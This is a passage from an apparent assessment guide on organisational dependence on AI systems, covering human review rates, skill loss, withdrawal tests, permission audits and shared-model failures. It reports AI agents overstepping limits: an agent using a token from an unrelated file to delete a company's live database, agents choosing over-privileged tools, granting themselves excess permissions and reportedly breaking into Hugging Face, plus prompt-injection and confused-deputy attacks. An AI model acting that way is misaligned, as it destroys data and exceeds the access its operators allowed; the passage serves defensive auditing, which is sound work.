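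The rate varied a lot between actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the overreach was arguably helpful, so allowing it wasn't always a mistake. The prompts were also in plain language, and the short session left little time for a habit to form. The 59.6% figure is therefore probably closer to the best that can be expected from human approval than to the rate after months of routine work.

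People can also rely on AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An insurer therefore shouldn't use a catch rate from a coding study, even though the invented 14% is close to Anthropic's result.

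Many fields have no existing figure for how much AI output goes unchecked. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on AI tools that write clinical notes, points out that studies measure the time and effort these tools save, but not whether clinicians catch the errors in the notes. Hospitals rely on clinicians' review to keep those errors out of patients' records.

### When reflexive approval changes the autonomy tier

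Hsu and colleagues count a T2 deployment as T3 if its reviewers approve everything by reflex, and measurements like these can show whether they do. To claim T2, an organisation needs both an approval step in the software and an approval log showing that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them.

A T2 reviewer is supposed to stop each mistake before it takes effect, while at T3 a person takes over only when the system signals that it needs help. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it doesn't stop mistakes, so counting her as a safeguard on every action would be misleading. Once the deployment is in T3, its owner has to show that the system detects when it needs help and that a person can take over in time.

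Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at approval times, edit rates, rejection rates and whether the reviewer sees exactly which resource an action will affect. They also propose periodic seeded-error tests. They don't say what catch rate is too low for T2, so an assessor has to use her judgement and explain it.

The insurer's log might pass a quick inspection, because staff reject 165 recommendations a month and presumably spend longer on some claims than on others, but the seeded-error test makes T2 much harder to defend. T3 may not fit the claims assistant either. If the assistant presents all its recommendations in the same way, however doubtful they are, staff get no signal to take over. The assessor could then reasonably label the deployment U, for unprofiled, until the insurer either gets its staff to check the claims or gives the assistant a working way to signal when staff should take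 over.

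## Testing whether the work could continue without the system

An organisation can check an AI system's output perfectly and still be unable to work without it. Even if the insurer's staff caught all 500 of the claims assistant's monthly errors, they would still be checking recommendations, which is quicker than deciding 10,000 claims from scratch. An assessor must therefore also measure fallback capacity, the ability of people or other systems to do the work if the AI system becomes unavailable.

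### Staff, skills and procedures

Fallback capacity disappears when the people who did the work leave, when those who stay forget how to do it, or when nobody keeps the data and instructions that manual work needs. The time it takes to rebuild varies a lot between professions, but these rough estimates are a starting point:

| What is missing | How to rebuild it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Recall people from other teams, or hire | Days for a recall, months for new hires |
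| Skill | Supervised practice | Weeks for people who once did the work, months or years for people who never learned it |
| Data and procedures | Find old records and write down the steps | Days if someone kept them, but some records are gone for good |

The bank that stopped collecting payslips could start again tomorrow, for example, but it would have none for its existing borrowers.

All three losses occurred at a Nordic accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) calls AccComp. From 2008 the firm used a program that calculated how much value its clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost each year, and prepared the tax reports. In 2015 managers removed the program to simplify the firm's IT. Its replacement couldn't do these calculations, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

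The employee responsible for keeping colleagues' knowledge up to date resigned soon afterwards. Some of the other accountants had forgotten how to do the work, and at least one had never learned. They also didn't know everything the program had been doing. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. The old program had made an adjustment automatically, and nobody had made it since. The firm had to pay the program's vendor to trace the errors.

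In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues report that the accountants rebuilt the procedure from old client records and from spreadsheets they extracted from the program. They also wrote manuals and took courses. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, around two years after the program's removal.

This was conventional software at a single firm, and the 2018 paper relies on only three people who had used both the old program and its replacement. But the case shows how a very reliable system can become critical. The accountants trusted the program because it rarely made mistakes, and the harm began only after it was gone.

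### Skill loss among doctors

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The system was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

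The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than lost skill might explain the fall. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) points out that the study has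 no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they find.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But something else may also have changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but if AI helps doctors find adenomas, the figure should have risen.

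A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

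This trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the Polish doctors may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the effect would matter most at the start of an outage.

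There is little evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss from AI in only one clinical study, the Polish one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts that study with many contrary findings about earlier technologies. The Polish researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

### Skill loss in software and other work

In software, the clearest evidence concerns people who never acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that those with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI group wasn't significantly faster, and that those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

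*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Participants did better with AI on tasks such as arithmetic and reading. But when they lost access after about ten minutes of use, they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more often. Because they had used it so briefly, they had probably lost motivation rather than skill.

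But AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had studied with it scored higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost theirs. An assessor should therefore find out how staff use a system as well as how often. All these experiments were short, so they didn't measure the effects of years of use.

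### What people do when a model is unavailable

On 29 September 2026, many users of Anthropic's Claude models couldn't sign in or start new sessions. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), the errors began at 14:00 UTC and most services recovered at 14:59. An hour's delay would hardly matter to an insurer that decides claims over weeks, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital that uses a model in emergencies. Switching to another company's model may not help, because several can fail together. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) describes user reports of such a failure on 3 September.

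Anthropic's log doesn't cover what users did in the meantime. The closest evidence comes from a planned withdrawal. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without language models for four days. Some put tasks off or abandoned them. Others accepted lower quality, changed their schedules or worked overtime. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Two participants, however, found other people more helpful than the model.

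These people were chosen for their dependence on language models, so most workers would probably cope better. But they knew the models would be back in four days, and one said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, whereas people can't choose when a real outage happens.

Developers seem to have coped well when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of the block, which used data on 36,000 GitHub users. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), experienced developers' overall productivity didn't change, though they became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. But ChatGPT was only a few months old then, and developers who now leave whole tasks to agents might find an interruption much harder.

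### How to run a withdrawal test

In a withdrawal test, an organisation takes the system away from part of the work for a planned period and measures how well people manage. The assessor should record:

- **Throughput:** how many cases each person completes.
- **Error rate:** how many decisions a sampled re-review finds to be wrong.
- **Time to recover:** how long it takes staff to reach an acceptable level of service, and how long it then takes to clear the backlog.

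She should pick the staff at random, because volunteers are likely to be those who feel most confident working without the system. The staff also need to lose access to other AI tools, or the test may only show that they can switch chatbots. Oh et al. offered participants browser extensions that block such tools.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of withdrawing the system from that of a busy month. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) measured social effects rather than work, but its design is worth copying. The study randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or a single day. Both groups gave up AI, so they were less likely to behave differently just because they knew they were in an experiment.

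The test shouldn't put anyone at risk. The system can keep running in the background so that managers can restore it at once, and they should agree in advance when they would do so. The assessor should keep checking the work for some months after the test, because at AccComp the errors took months to appear. A partial test will probably make working without the system look easier than it is, since staff can ask colleagues who still have it.

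Many organisations instead use a desk exercise, in which managers talk through what they would do. This is cheap and safe, and it can reveal obvious gaps, such as a manual that nobody can find. But it provides weaker evidence because it depends on what people believe about their own work. Participants in the South Korean study often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. At AccComp, the accountants couldn't list the features they needed in the new system because they didn't know what the old one did.

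Good results with AI don't reliably show how well people would work without it, either. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance with AI overestimated their later performance without it by 0.22 correct answers a minute, compared with an average of 3.42 a minute on their own.

### Setting a deadline for recovery

The insurer has 20 reviewers. It takes the claims assistant away from four of them for a month, and they decide 800 claims, or 200 each. At that rate, all 20 could decide 4,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each month. Without the assistant, the backlog would grow by 6,000 a month.

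Business-continuity planners, who prepare organisations for events such as fires and IT failures, judge whether that is acceptable by first working out the longest interruption the organisation could survive, called the maximum tolerable period of disruption. They then set a shorter deadline for restoring an agreed level of service, called the recovery time objective. The insurer may already have these figures for its claims department, and the assessor can use them.

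Suppose the insurer must decide every claim within 30 days, handles claims in order of arrival and normally has no queue. After 50 days without the assistant, the backlog would be 10,000 claims. Those claims would take 30 days to process even with the assistant back, so a new claim would wait that long. The maximum tolerable period is therefore about 50 days, and a recovery time objective of 30 days would leave some margin.

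The assessor can compare the insurer's options with that deadline. The insurer would need 50 reviewers to handle every claim unaided, so it would have to hire 30 more. If recruiting and training them took three months, the backlog would reach 18,000 claims before the new reviewers started. The insurer could meet the deadline with a second AI system, but only if it had already tested that system on claims.

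Restoring the service also wouldn't clear the backlog. After a 30-day interruption, the insurer would have 6,000 claims waiting. If overtime raised its output to 12,000 claims a month, it would need another three months to catch up.

A test that uses one deadline for every claim can also miss the worst harm. A patient waiting for approval of urgent surgery can't wait 30 days, while someone claiming for new glasses probably can. If fewer than 4,000 claims a month are urgent, the reviewers could decide those first, and losing the assistant would be much less dangerous than the backlog suggests.

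### When it is reasonable not to keep a fallback

Societies already depend on many technologies. Few people could farm without machinery or run a modern city without electricity, and hardly anyone thinks we should all practise doing so. By this reasoning, losing a manual skill matters only if the technology might plausibly become unavailable, and the time spent maintaining the skill could go to something more useful. AccComp's accounting manager was glad that his team understood the work again, but said that profit margins were too thin to keep doing it by hand.

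In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilot. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can pay more attention to deciding which ones matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate measurements of performance with and without it.

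This is a good argument against keeping every old skill, but it is weaker for AI than for calculators. Anyone whose calculator breaks can buy another that gives the same answers, whereas a replacement model may make different mistakes. A vendor can also retire a model or raise its price. And an organisation may need to switch a system off because it has started to cause harm.

Withdrawal is therefore plausible for most AI systems, but the fallback needn't be a full staff with all the old skills. A hospital, for example, prepares for power failures by keeping a generator for the equipment that patients can't live without, and testing it regularly.

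## Auditing what the system can technically do

A hospital that could manage for weeks without its AI system may still have given that system a password that lets it delete patient records. An assessor therefore has to audit the system's effective permissions, meaning everything it can reach, regardless of what the documents say. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines nearly the same thing as a set of pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource, such as "delete" and "the customer database". A pair belongs in the set if the agent can make the operation happen, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach.

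The audit has five steps:

1. List every identity the system uses.
2. List the permissions each identity has.
3. Compare these with the permissions the system used in the past 90 days and with those its task needs.
4. Follow indirect reach through stored keys, other accounts, tools and other agents.
5. Rank what remains by how hard it would be to undo the damage.

### Listing identities and permissions

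An identity here is anything the system can log in with, such as a user account, a service account (one made for a program rather than a person), a key or a token. To find these identities, the assessor should check the system's configuration files, which list the accounts its operators meant it to use. The assessor should also check login records on the systems it connects to, which may reveal others, such as an engineer's personal account that someone borrowed for testing and never replaced. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running.

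The list of permissions should come from the systems that enforce them. An account often gets most of its permissions from groups, so adding an agent to the "claims staff" group may give it permissions that nobody wrote down.

Some permissions are in the agent's own settings. Claude Code, for example, has allow-rules, which let users approve commands in advance. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for the shell, the text interface that controls a computer. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that approves every Python command also approves a Python program that deletes the user's files. If these are all percentages of active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who had created a shell rule had created one broad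 enough to run any code.

The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks and at that rate would have reached roughly three-quarters by December. But in August Anthropic began making auto mode the default, and auto mode ignores rules this broad. It doesn't delete them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so an assessor should record both the rules and the mode.

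### Granted, used and needed

Logs show which permissions a system has used. Ninety days of logs are enough to cover weekly and monthly jobs but not annual ones, so the assessor should ask about year-end work before calling a permission unused.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data security company Cyera, gives the example of a sales manager with eight permissions, such as viewing, editing, deleting and exporting sales opportunities. In 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits three, so she has used two of her eight permissions, or 25%. By this method, someone who may read 500 records but reads only one has fully used that permission. An assessor should therefore also count how many records the system opens.

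Oso and Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers and found that the workers used 4% of them in 90 days. Both companies sell products that address unused permissions, so they benefit from a dramatic figure. The study also measured people's permissions, not agents', and many of these people hardly opened the applications. Those who did anything in them used 17% of their permissions. Unused permissions still matter if an agent inherits an employee's account, because the agent gets all of them.

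An agent may use a permission it doesn't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Parkinson and colleagues gave eleven AI models tasks with six tools each, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. They designed the tasks so that the ordinary tools were enough, but six of the models still chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases.

*FORTIS* (2026), another set of tests, suggests some reasons. Models preferred tools that required fewer details, even when they had the details. When a request covered several items, they tended to pick a tool that could act on everything at once instead of using a narrower tool several times.

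Instructions that agents download can have the same effect. *SkillScope* (2026) examined published "skills", packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a new task. In 7,033 (42%) of the researchers' 16,743 test tasks, the agent did more than the task required. This suggests that a log of the permissions an agent has used is a poor guide to the permissions it needs, although the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

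The assessor can work out which permissions the system needs by choosing the narrowest one that is enough for each step of its task. She can then run a test copy with only those permissions and see what fails.

This is harder for an agent whose tasks keep changing. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in collections called repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user logs it in with a common type of token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A read-only token for that one repository would be much safer, but it wouldn't let the assistant change any code, which the next task might require.

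*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could work out the permissions needed each time. Until an organisation does this, the assessor should compare the agent's permissions with what each type of task needs, taking each type separately. For example, an agent that always has write access but needs it only for a Friday task has excess permissions the rest of the week.

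### Following indirect reach

A system's own permissions may let it obtain others. The assessor can find these by drawing a graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that a system with access to the first can use the second. She starts with the identities from step 1, which form the set $R_0$, and adds whatever the arrows lead to:

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\,y : \text{an arrow leads to } y \text{ from something in } R_k\,\}.$$

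She repeats this until a round adds nothing new to the set. The system's effective permissions are everything it can do with the items in the final set.

Suppose a company has an agent that writes up meeting notes. According to its documents, it can read a shared drive and post in the staff chat. The search goes like this:

| Round | What it adds | How the agent could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | This is the starting point |
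| 1 | The shared drive and the staff chat | The account has permission to use both |
| 2 | A website key and the purchasing agent | An engineer left the key in a file on the drive, and the purchasing agent acts on chat messages |
| 3 | The web server and the company's payment card | The key opens the server, and the purchasing agent can use the card |
| 4 | The customer database | Its password is in the server's settings |
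| 5 | Nothing | The search ends |

An agent that was supposed to read files and post messages can also delete the company's customer records and spend the company's money. Based on the table, a simple fix would be for the engineer to replace the website key and keep the new one off the drive. The agent would then lose its route to both the server and the database.

Some arrows apply only under certain conditions. If the database accepted the password only from office computers, the assessor should add the database only if the agent could also use one of those computers. A first pass can ignore such conditions. This makes the system look more powerful than it is, but checking a false alarm may take an hour, whereas the company could lose its customer records through a missed route.

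The search can also miss routes, because the assessor can map only the connections she knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident the evaluator METR investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The break-in shows that agents can reach more than people have given them access to.

### The PocketOS deletion

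On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

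To do that, the agent needed a token. It looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also worked for every other operation on Railway's programming interface, including deletion. The agent sent one command, and in nine seconds Railway deleted the live data and the backups stored on the same volume.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

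Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway did recover it, from separate disaster backups kept at another site. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane, who had confirmed the recovery on the Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, also states that the customer got all its data back. The lasting loss was therefore small, but the rental firms had to get through a working Saturday without three months of records.

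The two companies disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project, but acknowledged that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts may be partly right. As he describes it, a project token limits access to one project but doesn't restrict the operations allowed within it, so a token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the older interface that the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface too.

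When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it is the true one. The agent's written instructions also prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested, but these instructions did not stop the token from working.

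An audit of the accounts that PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would have missed this token. Step 4 could have found it, because it was in a file the agent could read. The assessor would also have had to check what the token allowed, not just its intended purpose, since Crane himself thought it only managed web addresses.

### The confused deputy

Nobody attacked PocketOS, but a person who lacks a permission can sometimes get a program that has it to act on their behalf. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

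Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns code people write into code a computer can run. They could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging information. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong:

1. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, because it had to record how much computer time each customer used. Customers did not have this permission.
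2. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging information.
3. The computer checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file. It could.
4. The compiler overwrote the billing records.

The check worked as designed, but it tested whether the compiler could write to that file, when it should have tested whether the customer could. The compiler had some rights of its own and others on behalf of the customer, and the computer didn't distinguish between them.

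The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example with an AI agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the employee had no right to delete them. In another of the agency's examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by an AI purchasing agent and can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the records, so the company takes longer to notice the attack.

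AI agents are easier to confuse than the compiler was. A Tymshare customer could supply only code and a file name, but an agent may act on any text it reads, including text from strangers. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent will process. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories, which the attacker couldn't open, and publish what it found.

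That attack required access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The researcher Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each of the three may look harmless in a list of permissions, so the assessor should also look for dangerous combinations. Withdrawing one permission before granting another doesn't always prevent the combination. An agent that reads a confidential file, loses access to it and later gains the ability to send email may still have the file's contents in its working memory.

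For each permission, the assessor should ask who can influence the agent's requests and whether those people could do the same thing themselves. The insurer's claims assistant reads documents from patients and clinics, so the assessor has to consider what would happen if one of them contained instructions to the assistant.

### Ranking what remains

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate, especially for something that hasn't happened yet. Starting with reversibility avoids that problem, and the action classes in an Agent Reliability Profile provide a rough initial ordering.

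An audit needs to assess read access separately, because a system can leak data without write access and nobody can undo a leak. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting read permissions 1, write permissions 3 and administrative permissions 9, but these weights deliberately leave out confidentiality. On a scale Anthropic uses to grade harm by AI agents, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

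Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the action. PocketOS couldn't restore its recent data, but Railway could. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and then couldn't put them back. The harm was trivial, but the case shows that a system with permission to remove people may not have permission to restore them. The assessor should find out who could reverse each action, how long it would take and whether anyone has tried.

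The claims assistant's account has 40 permissions. It used 10 of them in the past 90 days and needs only 8 of those. Of the 32 excess permissions, 30 went unused. The assistant used the other two without needing to, for instance by opening a patient's whole medical history when the documents for one claim would have been enough.

Twenty of the 32 let the assistant read records, and 11 let it edit notes and labels, which the insurer can restore from saved versions. The last one lets it change payees' bank details. If the insurer sends a payment before someone notices a wrong change, the money goes to the wrong account and the insurer may never get it back, even though the change looks like an ordinary edit to an internal record and anyone with the old details could reverse it.

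Staff who confirm the assistant's recommendations would be unlikely to catch this, because they check whether the insurer should pay a claim, not which account the money will go to. The first person to notice might be a patient whose payment hasn't arrived.

The number of excess permissions is therefore a poor measure of danger. If the insurer removed 31 of the 32 and left this one, it could report a 97% reduction, but the worst possible outcome would be just as bad.

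### Why permissions accumulate

When an agent has too little access, it fails and someone complains the same day, whereas excess access causes no trouble until there is an accident. People who set up agents therefore have an immediate reason to add permissions and hardly any reason to remove them.

Many agents start with too much access because they inherit the rights of the person who created them, as do the home-made agents that staff run on their own computers. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) quotes Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, as saying that organisations constantly miss this.

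Others gain access over time. Oso describes companies granting permissions to unblock a project, fix a problem or run a report, and then never withdrawing them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, the company gave the agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviewed its permissions only when it was first deployed.

Agents can also grant excessive permissions themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating mobile phones granted unnecessary permissions in ordinary pop-up windows, with no attacker involved. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. An assessor should therefore check whether an agent can grant permissions to itself or anyone else.

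Prototypes can also leave powerful keys in use. A developer testing an idea may give the prototype such a key, intending to replace it later. The prototype then goes into service with the same key, or it fails and the developer may leave the key active. In a survey for Cequence, about 31% of respondents said they were moving prototypes into production, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Organisations had also paused or dropped about three in ten pilots, often without cleaning up the credentials.

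An account can lose its owner over time. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says companies leave some things in place because nobody has a reason to look at them again, including credentials with no expiry date and agents whose original owner has moved on. It cites a survey by the security company Netwrix in which 76% of organisations did not fully govern or monitor their non-human identities. Nobody can confirm that an account without an owner is safe to close, so a cautious administrator leaves it open.

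Some permanent access can reasonably be justified. The article cites another survey, by the security company Delinea, in which 74% of organisations said that agents and other programs need permanent access to keep services running. If a hospital's monitoring agent lost its access at 3 a.m. because a permission had expired, patients could be at risk. But this justifies permanent access only to what the agent needs, so it wouldn't justify letting the claims assistant change bank details.

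Organisations seem to overestimate how well they control their agents' access. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of survey respondents were confident their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least privilege necessary. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted the survey, but Cequence sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in showing this gap. The sample was also fairly small, at 202 IT and security leaders in organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

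The 33% is a share of respondents, as SecurityInfoWatch makes clear, although some reports of the survey claimed that 33% of agents have least privilege. The 94% includes people who were only moderately confident. Even so, the two figures imply that at least 61% of respondents were confident about their agents' access without applying least privilege. A few of them may be right to be confident, because an agent with permanent permissions can happen to have the correct ones.

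Many of these organisations would find this hard to check. In the same survey, 47% couldn't reliably list all their agents, which is the first step in an audit. 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, so they would struggle to work out which permissions it had used in the past 90 days.

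## Adding up dependence on a few foundation models

An assessor can audit one deployment thoroughly and still not know how many others would fail at the same time. Suppose 2,000 pharmacies use AI assistants to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A dozen software companies sell these assistants, but all of them run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model used to build many different products. If one pharmacy loses its assistant for a day, it can send urgent customers to the pharmacy next door, so an assessor who assumes that other pharmacies are working normally could reasonably rate its dependence as low. But if all 2,000 lose their assistants on the same day, the pharmacy next door can't help.

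Shared cloud services and agent platforms can cause the same problem. Users who rely on the same thing can fail together in three ways:

- **The same wrong answers:** the model makes the same mistake for everyone who asks.
- **The same outage:** the service stops, and everyone who needs it has to wait.
- **The same withdrawal or change:** the supplier or a government removes or alters the model.

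An outage is much easier to notice than a shared mistake. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record people from banks, technology companies and universities saying that an outage could cause problems that spread between firms within minutes, while shared errors might spread slowly and be noticed only when someone compared several firms.

### Rejected by every lender

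Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly rejects 10% of the applicants who would have repaid a loan. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant depends on how much their decisions have in common:

| How the lenders decide | Chance that all ten wrongly reject the applicant | Expected number out of 100,000 good applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | One in ten billion | Almost certainly none |
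| A shared judgement governs 30% of cases, and they decide the rest independently | About 0.03 | About 3,000 |
| One shared model decides every case | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The middle row is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1^{10}$, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cases. Each lender has the same 10% error rate in every row, so auditing the lenders one by one would not reveal any difference between the rows. Someone whom one lender wrongly rejects can almost always borrow from another if the lenders decide independently, but if they share a model, the others will reject that person too.

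Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenization". They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all decision-makers fail the person})}{\prod_i \Pr(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails the person})}.$$

A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than they would by chance. For two lenders that share the model above, $H = 0.1/0.01 = 10$. For all ten lenders, $H$ is a billion, so values of $H$ are comparable only between groups with the same number of decision-makers.

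Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data raises $H$. They trained small models for several prediction tasks on German credit records and US census data. In one version, they trained all the models on the same people's records, and in the other, they trained each model on different people's records from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although error rates were almost identical in the two versions. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness audit that compares only groups could miss it.

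Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a shared model, CLIP, failed the same people less consistently than classifiers trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of one small dataset. These experiments used small models and tasks such as spotting earrings in photographs, so they provide little evidence about lending with today's models, but they show that sharing a component doesn't always make outcomes more alike.

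People don't decide independently either. Lenders read the same credit files, and recruiters at different companies may share a prejudice, so one in ten billion is not a realistic figure for human decisions. But prejudice varies between companies, which gives an applicant some chance of finding a fairer employer. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.

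### How a more accurate system can make hiring worse

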